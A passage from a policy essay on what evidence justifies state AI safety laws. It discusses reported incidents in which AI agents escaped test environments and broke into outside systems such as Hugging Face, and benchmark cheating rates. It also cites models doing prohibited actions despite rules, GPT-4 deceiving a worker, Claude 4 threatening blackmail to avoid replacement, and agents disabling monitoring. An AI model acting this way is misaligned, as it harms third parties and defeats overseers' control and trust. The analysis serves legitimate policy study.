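Their argument fits the escapes well, because a mistaken internet connection and an unread log are facts about how a company works, whichever model it is running. But a spending trigger would miss a small firm that built a dangerous model cheaply. California combined computation and revenue triggers in SB 53, which is untidy but makes the law depend less on either measure.

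### From social media and other industries

Legislators often compare AI companies to social media companies, which also gave new products to huge numbers of people and kept the usage data. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed the company's unpublished internal research on Instagram, which it owned. About a third of teenage girls in the research said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

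Haugen's documents, like the tobacco companies' internal documents, show a company keeping quiet about a harm it had studied. They support requiring AI developers to disclose their research on how chatbots affect teenagers, since chatbots could cause harm in much the same way, through long use by a vulnerable person.

Studies of how social media affects teenagers are poor evidence about AI agents escaping their test environments. Social media harms its users gradually, while an agent that breaks into a computer can, in one run, harm a company that has never used the product. The incentives also differ, because a social media company earns more when people stay longer, but a developer earns nothing from an escape. A developer does save time and money by testing quickly in a poorly secured environment, and evidence of those savings would be more useful to a legislature than more research on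 teenagers and social media.

Social media companies and AI developers also face different existing safeguards. Federal law largely protects social media companies from lawsuits over what their users post. It is much less clear that this protection covers what an AI developer's own model writes or does, so people harmed by AI may have a better chance in court than people harmed by social media posts. Developers could argue that this makes new rules less necessary, although lawsuits help only victims who know what happened to them.

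Lawmakers sometimes want to borrow a method of regulation rather than evidence of harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to banking and insurance, where American regulators supervise companies because risky products change too quickly to regulate one at a time. The comparison holds if AI products also change quickly, even if they cause different harms, but it doesn't justify copying a particular threshold or deadline from banking law.

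### From small AI firms to large ones

Evidence about what a safety measure costs a small firm usually applies well to a large one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers, from the startup Magic to Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Magic's policy includes conditions for halting a model's development, while Amazon's does not. Amazon could hardly argue that it can't afford to write such conditions. It could still argue that obeying them would cost far more at a company of its size, and a startup's written commitment doesn't show otherwise.

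Evidence of harm transfers less reliably from one party to another because its relevance depends on what caused the harm. Suppose a startup's AI agent deletes a customer's database. If nobody at the startup was checking what the agent could access, the incident is weak evidence about a large developer with a full security team. If the agent ignored a clear instruction not to delete anything, the incident may be strong evidence, especially if the startup was renting the model from a large developer. An investigator would then only need to find out how much the startup's own software contributed.

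Large developers also depend on smaller firms for some of their safety work. In Anthropic's July incidents, the internet connection was open because of an outside testing partner's mistake. A weakness at a testing company can therefore be direct evidence about every developer that hires it.

A smaller company's record may also look reassuring only because the company has fewer runs. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong at both a startup with 20,000 runs a year and a developer with 20 million, the startup will have about two incidents a year and the developer about 2,000.

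### From one frontier developer to another

In early December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes results from 25 scenarios on how often AI agents cheat on tasks.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
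| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. A developer near the top of the table could reasonably ask why a legislature should regulate it based on results for a model near the bottom.

That objection works against some rules. If a state banned all AI agents from working without a human watching, and its main evidence was the 62.8 percent figure, OpenAI would have a good case that the ban was far too broad. If a court applied rational basis review, OpenAI would probably lose, but it could still make that case to legislators.

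But the objection is weakened by the gap between the two Google models, which is about 55 percentage points and larger than the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7. A developer's name is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves, and a state can't safely exempt a company on the basis of one model's good result. OpenAI, for example, has the best result in the table, yet its models broke into Hugging Face earlier in the year.

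The variation is a reason to require the same testing and reporting from every developer, because nobody could have guessed these numbers from the companies' reputations. It is also a reason to base restrictions on the results. A legislature could require the same cheating test for every frontier model and add duties only for models that cheat above a stated rate.

Cheating also seems common to the whole group. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. The institute, UK AISI, counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It had not prompted any model to cheat.

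Comparing cheating rates from different testers is risky. UK AISI used another AI model to look for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly describes its figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model. If one tester's tool catches 90 percent of cheating and another's catches 45 percent, the second tester will report half as much cheating for the same model.

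An average over 25 scenarios can also hide where a model cheats. If each scenario had the same number of runs, a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2. A model that cheated in 4 percent of the runs in every scenario would get the same score. A company could avoid the first model's cheating by not using it for one kind of task, but the second model might cheat on any of them. A legislature should ask for the results by scenario before it uses the average.

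Cheating on a task is different from escaping from a test environment. A model that looks up the answers to a coding exercise has broken a rule without entering anyone's computer. The table shows that models differ in how well they stay within limits, but a state that wants to regulate escapes should put the escapes first in its findings.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't identify the developers. In a 2025 challenge run with UK AISI, Gray Swan (2025) invited the public to make 22 anonymous models misbehave. Participants succeeded about 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 percent. They were competing for prizes, so the rate reflects their skill and persistence as well as the models' weaknesses. Results like these can support a rule for all the developers, but nobody could use them as evidence against one company.

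### Adjusting a borrowed rate

Developers' incident rates can differ simply because their models work in different conditions. A lawmaker can correct for this by taking the rates from the source party and the mix of conditions from the target party:

target rate = sum over conditions of (rate in that condition × the target's share of runs in that condition)

Suppose one developer's models cause 4 incidents per 1,000 runs with internet access and 0.5 per 1,000 without it. A second developer gives its models access in half of its runs, and a third in only a tenth. Their expected rates per 1,000 runs are:

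- second developer: (4 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 2.25
- third developer: (4 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.85

If the first developer connects 80 percent of its own runs, its overall rate is 3.3. Applying that rate to the third developer would overstate the problem almost fourfold. Only the developers know their mix of conditions, so a state that wants to correct for the difference has to ask them for that information.

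The method assumes that runs with internet access are equally likely to go wrong at every developer, and that the same is true of runs without it. Gray Swan's figures are a reason to doubt that. If the third developer's model were ten times as likely to cause an incident both with and without access, its rate would be 8.5 instead of 0.85, and the difference between models would matter much more than the difference in access.

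The method also fails if the conditions are too broad. Suppose half of the first developer's connected runs were cybersecurity tests, with 7.5 incidents per 1,000, and the other half were office work, with 0.5. The average is still 4. If the second developer's connected runs were all office work, its expected rate would be 0.5 per 1,000, not 2.25. Splitting the runs by task as well as by access would fix this, but each split leaves fewer incidents for calculating each rate.

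The formula also cannot cover a condition that the source party never experienced. If only one developer lets its agents operate laboratory equipment, no other party's data can supply a rate for that condition.

The best check is to test some of the target's own runs, but this requires many runs. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without an incident would be compatible with both 2.25 and 0.85 incidents per 1,000 runs. With 10,000 runs, a regulator would expect about 22 incidents at the higher rate and eight or nine at the lower one, and could probably tell the two rates apart.

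The example duty doesn't require this precision, because at 0.85 incidents per 1,000 runs, a developer with a million runs a year would still have about 850 to report.

### From one model generation to the next

Evidence can be about the right party and still be too old, as in *Shelby County*. Evidence about AI models may become outdated within a few months. Claude Mythos 5 escaped from weakened test environments 39 percent of the time, but the rate for Mythos 5.2 was 3.1 percent, so applying the earlier figure to Anthropic's later model would have been badly wrong.

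Evidence about what a model can do generally applies to later versions better than evidence about what it tends to do. If one version can exploit a flaw in a server, the next one probably can too, since developers rarely release a flagship model with weaker skills. Whether it will exploit the flaw without permission depends on its training, which developers change each time. A legislature can reasonably rely on last year's tests of hacking skill, but it should ask for new tests of behavior.

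Some of the conditions around a model also outlast it. A developer that replaces Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 may keep the same engineers, test partners and monitoring software. If a badly configured network caused an escape, replacing the model doesn't fix the network.

Harm can increase even when the rate of incidents falls. If the share of runs that go wrong halves while the number of runs grows tenfold, there will be five times as many incidents. According to The Decoder, UK AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if its rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and more damaging.

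Gemini 4 Neon cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the difference may have more to do with the type of model than its age, since Google uses the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models. A fair test of whether newer models behave better would compare two generations of the same type in the same scenarios.

### From government use to the developer

During the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon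 had not released its findings by November 26.

The companies' accounts don't settle the question. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. Fox News reported that the military has also said humans make the final decisions. Human review matters, but 1,000 targets in a day is more than 40 an hour, and how carefully anyone checked them depends on how many people shared the work.

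Whether the strike is evidence against a frontier developer depends on what went wrong. If someone gave the system an old picture of the site, even a perfect model could have marked the school as a target, and the remedy would be a rule about checking intelligence. If Palantir's software presented a guess as a confirmed fact, the strike would be evidence about Palantir. The strike would be strong evidence about the model's developer only if the model misread good information, since the developer might have found that weakness in tests.

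A developer may also have no way to see such a failure. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't read the prompts the military gives Claude, and it can't change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. A duty on the developer to report harm from military use would therefore require information that only the government and its contractors have.

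The developer knows what its own tests show. In emails before the war, Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A legislature could require developers to warn every government customer in writing about such limits. It could also require the military to record what an AI system recommended and who approved it. The Minab case already supports the record-keeping rule, because months later the public still doesn't know what the AI did. The evidence from Minab doesn't yet show that a frontier developer's model caused civilian deaths.

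### A common rule and a measure against one company

A legislature can base a rule for all developers on evidence about the group, even if a company with a clean record objects to guilt by association, as Justice Scalia did on Nevada's behalf. A measure against one company also needs a fact that distinguishes that company from its rivals. Two courts considered whether the Pentagon had such a fact when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and they reached opposite results.

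The military had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company under two laws. In an earlier order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never applied that designation to a domestic company.

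| | D.C. Circuit, September 25 | California district court, August 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product | An "adversary" who may "sabotage" or "subvert" a system |
| Evidence about Anthropic | It trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had refused government requests | It has no access to installed models, and the Pentagon had recorded no earlier concern |
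| Why the government acted | Anthropic refused a contract term | It wanted to punish public criticism |
| Result | Designation upheld, 2–1 | Designation set aside |

Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority looked at what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive. Katsas accepted, though, that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The court also relied on a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the court thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might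 "fail to engage".

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after installation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also counted Anthropic's past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

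Judge Rita Lin, in California, examined the Pentagon's record much more closely. The Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Emil Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Two days after calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat", he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon had earlier given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin also noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a sabotaged update.

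In California, the government repeatedly cited a refusal that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had encountered while using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Claude Gov has fewer safeguards, so this was evidence about a different product. A direct test of Claude Gov on military tasks would have been far more informative.

The two rulings only partly conflict. Both courts accepted that Anthropic had no plan to sabotage anything, and the D.C. Circuit said the California court had reasonably read the narrower statute before it. But they disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it had unlawfully retaliated for speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had acted because of the contract dispute.

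A simple way to judge evidence against one company is to check whether it applies equally to its competitors. Much of the case against Anthropic does. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks describe every frontier model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. All twelve of the policies METR compared include measures to prevent dangerous uses, so other developers restrict their models too. These facts would support a rule that the Pentagon test every AI supplier's models, but not a decision to exclude only one supplier.

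Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses" does pass the check. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed it could do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The argument is reasonable for systems the military depends on in combat, but it doesn't justify Hegseth's broader order, which barred defense contractors from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. Lin also set aside that order.

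The D.C. Circuit's reading could reach far beyond AI. National Law Review points out that a software company able to send updates, or to cut off a customer who doesn't pay, might also count as a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about hostile or deceptive interference, not restrictions a supplier imposes openly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary rather than Congress's own account of the threat. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree,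 because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

State regulators shouldn't expect the deference that the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon on a question of national security. They would need better evidence about the company, and they would be wise to let the company respond to it before they act. A state that wanted to keep Gemini 3.8 Flash out of its own offices could cite the model's 62.8 percent cheating rate, which separates it from most of its rivals, and invite Google to challenge the test. The state couldn't use the same figure to exclude Gemini 4 Neon just because Google makes both models.

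## Matching the rule to the evidence and writing the record

A legislature with good evidence about the right companies still has to decide how strict a rule that evidence justifies. Legislators could cite the same escapes to support requiring a one-page report, a yearly audit or the shutdown of a model, and these would cost developers very different amounts.

### Eight duties, from lightest to heaviest

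| Duty | Evidence that would support it | Challenge it would meet |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices | Developers publishing too little for anyone to compare them | Forced speech, especially if developers must give opinions or predictions |
| Incident reporting | Confirmed incidents that existing law missed, and a case where a warning would have helped | Forced speech; doubts that officials will use the reports |
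| Whistleblower protection | Staff who kept quiet about specific dangers | Loss of trade secrets |
| Outside audit | Problems that outsiders found and the developer missed | Too few qualified and independent auditors |
| Mandatory safety standards | Repeated failures with the same fixable cause | Standards that go out of date |
| Licensing before release | Tests that reliably separate dangerous models from safe ones | A block on speech before publication, if a model's output is speech; too much power in one office |
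| Emergency shutdown | A developer that could not or would not stop a dangerous model | No hearing before the order; losses for customers |
| Cap on AI that improves itself | Measurements showing that AI is speeding up AI research and that people are losing oversight of it | Speculative harm and delayed benefits |

This order assumes the state uses each power. A shutdown power costs developers very little in a year when nobody uses it, while audits cost them money every year.

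The evidence for outside audits is mixed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on auditing standards, describes a booking program that American Airlines supplied to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that the program listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. In that case, an outsider exposed a profitable practice that a company had kept quiet about. But developers don't profit from escapes, so a better example for an AI audit is the fourth Anthropic incident, which the company found while gathering transcripts for METR to review.

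Rules that require audits also depend on having enough auditors. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentary newsletter Amuse on X, warns that a shortage of approved assessors could effectively ban new developers. The federal FRONTIER Act would reduce that danger by requiring continuous assessment only of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

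Licensing needs a test with a pass mark. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it wasn't obvious what standards AI systems should meet. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, according to the committee's analysis. Aviation inspectors have a long record of crashes to learn from, but the trial with 153 novices could not establish whether AI had helped them in the laboratory. A licensing office that relied on similar evidence would struggle to defend refusing a license.

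Ball objects to licensing for different reasons in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He doubts that one body could handle so many kinds of risk, and he thinks it would hold too much power over a basic technology. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed that developers submit details of their models to the Energy Department before release. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) argues that companies will invest less if the government can take over a product for being too capable.

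### When a rule is worth its cost

The earlier calculations for a reporting duty and a cap on self-improvement both follow one general formula. For one kind of disaster, the break-even point is:

yearly probability = yearly cost / (share of harm prevented × size of harm)

Suppose outside audits cost all developers together $20 million a year and would prevent 10 percent of the harm from a disaster:

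- $1 billion disaster: $20 million / (0.1 × $1 billion) = 20 percent a year
- $100 billion disaster: $20 million / (0.1 × $100 billion) = 0.2 percent a year

A legislator worried only about billion-dollar disasters would need to expect at least one every five years to vote for the audits. One worried about a disaster a hundred times larger would need to expect at least one every 500 years. The two could agree on what the audits would do and still vote differently.

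The share of harm prevented is usually the least certain number, because nobody has measured it for AI audits. If audits prevented 1 percent of the harm instead of 10, the break-even point would rise to 2 percent for the larger disaster. For the smaller one it would rise to 200 percent, so the audits could never be worth their cost.

The formula also leaves out smaller incidents. If 80 of them a year cost their victims $250,000 each, the total is $20 million, and audits that prevented a tenth of that loss would save $2 million. Subtracting that saving from the cost of the audits lowers the first break-even point from 20 to 18 percent.

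Rules also overlap. If an existing rule already prevents 10 percent of the harm, a second rule that prevents 10 percent of the rest prevents only 9 percent of the original harm. Its break-even point is about 22 percent, and higher if both rules prevent the same mistakes. A rule could increase the risk if it pushed work toward less careful developers.

Officials can use what they learn from a reporting duty to improve later rules, and the formula ignores this benefit. The benefit is easy to claim but hard to check, which is a good reason to give the duty a review date. The formula also treats a dollar spent by a developer as equal to a dollar lost by a stranger whose computer the developer's model broke into, and many people would disagree with that.

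No dollar value for human extinction is sensible. If an advocate picks a large enough one, any rule passes a cost-benefit test at any probability above zero, so a legislature that fears permanent harm should say so and defend its forecast directly. A rule that passes the test easily can still lose in court, because whether a law violates the First Amendment doesn't depend on whether it saves money.

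### What California's legislators cited in 2025

SB 53 opens with 16 findings. In them, the California Legislature cited *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* and testimony from its own hearings, but it did not cite any incident, count or company. Many of the findings are general statements, such as that transparency can advance accountability and public trust.

Two findings would be more useful in court. Legislators wrote that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some developers report too little to protect the public. That could support an argument that voluntary disclosure had failed, although the Legislature gave no example. They also wrote that prompt incident reports let the government assess and respond to threats, which the state could cite if a judge asked what the reports are for.

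The supporting evidence is in the committee papers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* relied on tests, exercises and experiments for its evidence of catastrophic risk:

- In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and got instructions for making and spreading them.
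- In 2022 researchers changed a drug-design system so that it favored toxic substances. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons.
- GPT-4 tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle meant to block bots, and claimed to have poor eyesight.
- Claude 4, told in an experiment that engineers would soon replace it, indicated that it would blackmail one of them.

The MIT exercise, like some of Anthropic's later ones, lacked a comparison group; all the students worked with chatbots. The drug-design study was about a specialized chemistry tool, which SB 53 would not cover. If anything, the study supports Newsom's complaint, when he vetoed SB 1047, that small specialized models might be just as dangerous as large ones.

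Committee staff acknowledged that the deceptive behavior came from research settings and that experts disagreed about the risk. But they also wrote that chatbots make up half of all internet activity, almost certainly misreading a figure for all automated programs. An opponent who found that mistake would use it to cast doubt on the rest of what they wrote.

The expert report behind the findings was more careful. It described deceptive behavior in tests as "currently benign" but possibly a sign of future harm, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. That wording separates what researchers had observed from what they inferred. One of the report's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later became chief global affairs officer at Anthropic, which had supported SB 53. Nothing suggests that this affected the report, but a legislature that relies on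 outside experts should record their ties to the industry and keep that record current.

The committee papers also show how the escapes of 2026 came to fall outside the law. In *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, Bennett (2025) noted critics' argument that there was too little evidence to justify regulation. The bill then defined a critical safety incident to include any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". By September the definition required death or bodily injury. Staff listed this among the changes made to address opposition, along with dropping outside audits and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections.

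The July wording might well have covered the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had to pay for the cleanup. Legislators had no comparable incident to cite in defense of that wording in 2025.

### What the escapes support in the November proposals

In November 2026 the Governor of California justified four proposals partly by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The figure is plausible. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", more than the company had disclosed publicly. But The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the state's allegations. The state also says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about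 the incidents, so some may not have been escapes.

| Proposal | What the escapes support | What rests on forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| State safety standards | Rules on isolating and monitoring tests | Standards for weapons risks |
| Outside oversight and wider reporting | Reports of every escape; outside checks on test security | The claim that auditors would prevent a catastrophe |
| Emergency shutdown | The claim that models can act outside their developer's control | The claim that a developer will fail to stop one in time |
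| Cap on self-improvement | Very little | Nearly all of it |

Standards for test environments have the second-best support, after reporting rules, because the known failures had specific causes, and a state could write a rule against each. For example, a testing partner left an internet connection open, and an OpenAI team missed the significance of earlier warnings.

The whistleblower proposal also has some direct support. Governor Newsom's panel wants to protect contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. An outside partner's mistake led to Anthropic's July incidents, so that partner's staff might have been the first people able to report the mistake.

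The shutdown power would be narrower than "kill switch" suggests. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. US courts have long let officials act before a hearing in real emergencies, such as when seizing spoiled food, so this design has a good chance of surviving a legal challenge.

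The power is meant for developers that refuse to contain a dangerous system, and no company in the known incidents is known to have refused. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that OpenAI temporarily paused some of its work on frontier models after the July intrusion. The best evidence for the power is OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 5, five days before its models began breaking into Hugging Face. A regulator who knew about the earlier signs might have ordered a longer pause, but without a reporting duty, no regulator would have known about them.

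The Governor's office argues for the cap by predicting that unchecked development "could" cause more frequent incidents and a loss of human control, and that the risk of catastrophe "will mount" without stronger oversight. These predictions may be right, but a model's break-in to a company's server doesn't show that the model can design a better one.

The panel has also recommended requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would provide better evidence. A state could start collecting those figures now and use them in the trigger for a conditional cap. If the share of computing power used this way rose quickly while staff checked less of the work, the case for a cap would be much stronger.

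### OpenAI's change of position

On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the summer's breakouts had triggered the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

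It is unclear how far OpenAI had moved. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* calls the request a "surprising 180" and says OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but that year's bill was SB 1047. Diario TI found that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom warned about the cost of fragmented regulation without naming SB 53. In February 2026, SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, was still answering questions about opposition to it, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies with concerns. OpenAI certainly became more supportive, but it may never have formally opposed SB 53.

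OpenAI's request for a monitoring duty is good evidence that monitoring is affordable, at least for a large developer, since a company rarely asks for a duty it can't meet. It is weaker evidence about what the law should cover. OpenAI's definition requires both a security breach and a threat to confidential information, so it probably wouldn't cover the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. It might also not cover a model that reached the internet and then stopped. OpenAI asked only for monitoring, so legislators would have to add a duty to report what the monitoring finds.

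OpenAI also has its own interests. It hopes state laws will become the basis for a national standard, and a rule based on its practices would probably cost its rivals more than it would cost OpenAI. A legislature can still cite the request if it also cites evidence from people who don't work for a developer.

### Critics of the state laws

The American Enterprise Institute is a think tank that often argues against regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This reasoning supports the lighter duties and weighs against fixed technical standards.

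CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that followed industry practice had become law. In the break-even formula, these modest laws would have a low compliance cost but possibly also a small share of harm prevented, because many developers were already doing what the laws require.

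*Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models. This is a good objection to making developers responsible for every harm from AI. If a hospital uses a model badly, a rule for hospitals will probably fit the problem better. But a model that escapes during testing does so before any hospital or bank has it, and only the developer can prevent the escape.

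In an earlier essay, *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell urged AI leaders to find their own solutions instead of passing the problem to politicians. Some have tried. Anthropic, for example, decided to cut internet access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI's request is evidence that it doesn't think voluntary measures are enough.

Other critics object mainly to states making the rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, wants a single federal statute that overrides state laws, because differing state laws are costly and confusing. California's reporting deadline already differs from the one in New York and Illinois. A state can reduce that cost by copying other states' deadlines and forms, and can ask developers what they spend on filing the same report in three states.

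In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer complain that a few states are imposing their preferences on the whole country. More evidence of escapes can't settle whether states or the federal government should make the rules. A model tested in California can break into a computer anywhere, which is at least as good an argument for a federal law as for a state one.

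The American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten* describes state AI rules as "fear-based laws and precautionary policies". That was a reasonable criticism of parts of SB 53's record in 2025, when legislators had little evidence beyond tests and forecasts. It is much less convincing against a duty to report escapes now that several companies have disclosed them, but it is still somewhat convincing against the proposed cap.

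### A model record for the example duty

A legislature could adopt something like this draft, after checking each statement with the companies it names.

> *Duty.* A frontier developer shall notify the Office of Emergency Services within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its model has reached a computer system outside its test environment without the developer's permission. The report shall give the date, the model, the kind of system reached and any known damage. Each year the developer shall also state how many test runs it carried out and how many it searched for such cases.
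>
> *Findings.*
>
> 1. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained login details and some private data.
> 2. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organizations' systems. It later found a fourth incident. Meta has also disclosed break-ins by its AI systems.
> 3. SB 53 did not require the developers to report these incidents.
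> 4. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. A report then would have given the Office about six weeks to ask questions and warn others before the intrusion at Hugging Face.
>
> *Sources.* OpenAI and Hugging Face published separate accounts of the July intrusion, and METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior. The findings about Anthropic and Meta rely mainly on the companies' own statements. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. The Legislature does not know how many tests OpenAI ran, and no finding depends on this allegation.
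>
> *Contrary evidence.* No known escape has killed or injured anyone. Anthropic attributes its July incidents mainly to a mistaken internet connection, and it has since cut live internet access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI has strengthened its isolation and monitoring. In deliberately weakened test environments, Claude Mythos 5.2 broke out far less often than Claude Mythos 5. The Legislature adopts the duty because a developer can reverse a voluntary change, and because the state cannot tell which other developers have made similar changes.
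>
> *Reason for the threshold.* The duty applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations because SB 53 already uses that figure. The Legislature does not find that danger begins there. The duty applies regardless of a developer's revenue, because a small company's model can do the same damage. It includes escapes that cause no damage, because they reveal the same failure of containment.
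>
> *Review date.* Reporting begins on January 1, 2028. By March 1, 2029, the Office shall publish the number of reports, the number of test runs and the warnings it issued. The duty ends on January 1, 2031, unless the Legislature renews it.

Some evidence supports the 72-hour deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic each told at least some of the victims within three days of discovering the July break-ins, but Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip, so a deadline could make some notifications faster. Newsom's panel prefers 48 hours and should explain what officials would do with the extra day.

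OpenAI's response to the state's lawsuit supports the case for a general rule. Its spokesperson said the suit singled out one company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be a good argument against suing OpenAI alone, but it is an even stronger argument for requiring every major developer to report.

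METR found no case in its collection in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring. But the attorney general's complaint cites an October report by OpenAI that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A legislature should ask OpenAI what happened. If models can interfere with the logs, the search requirement should also make developers keep copies that the models can't reach.

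The threshold will need review before 2031 because of the weaknesses that Ball and Ramakrishnan find in computation triggers. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and the Legislature could use those recommendations for this duty too.

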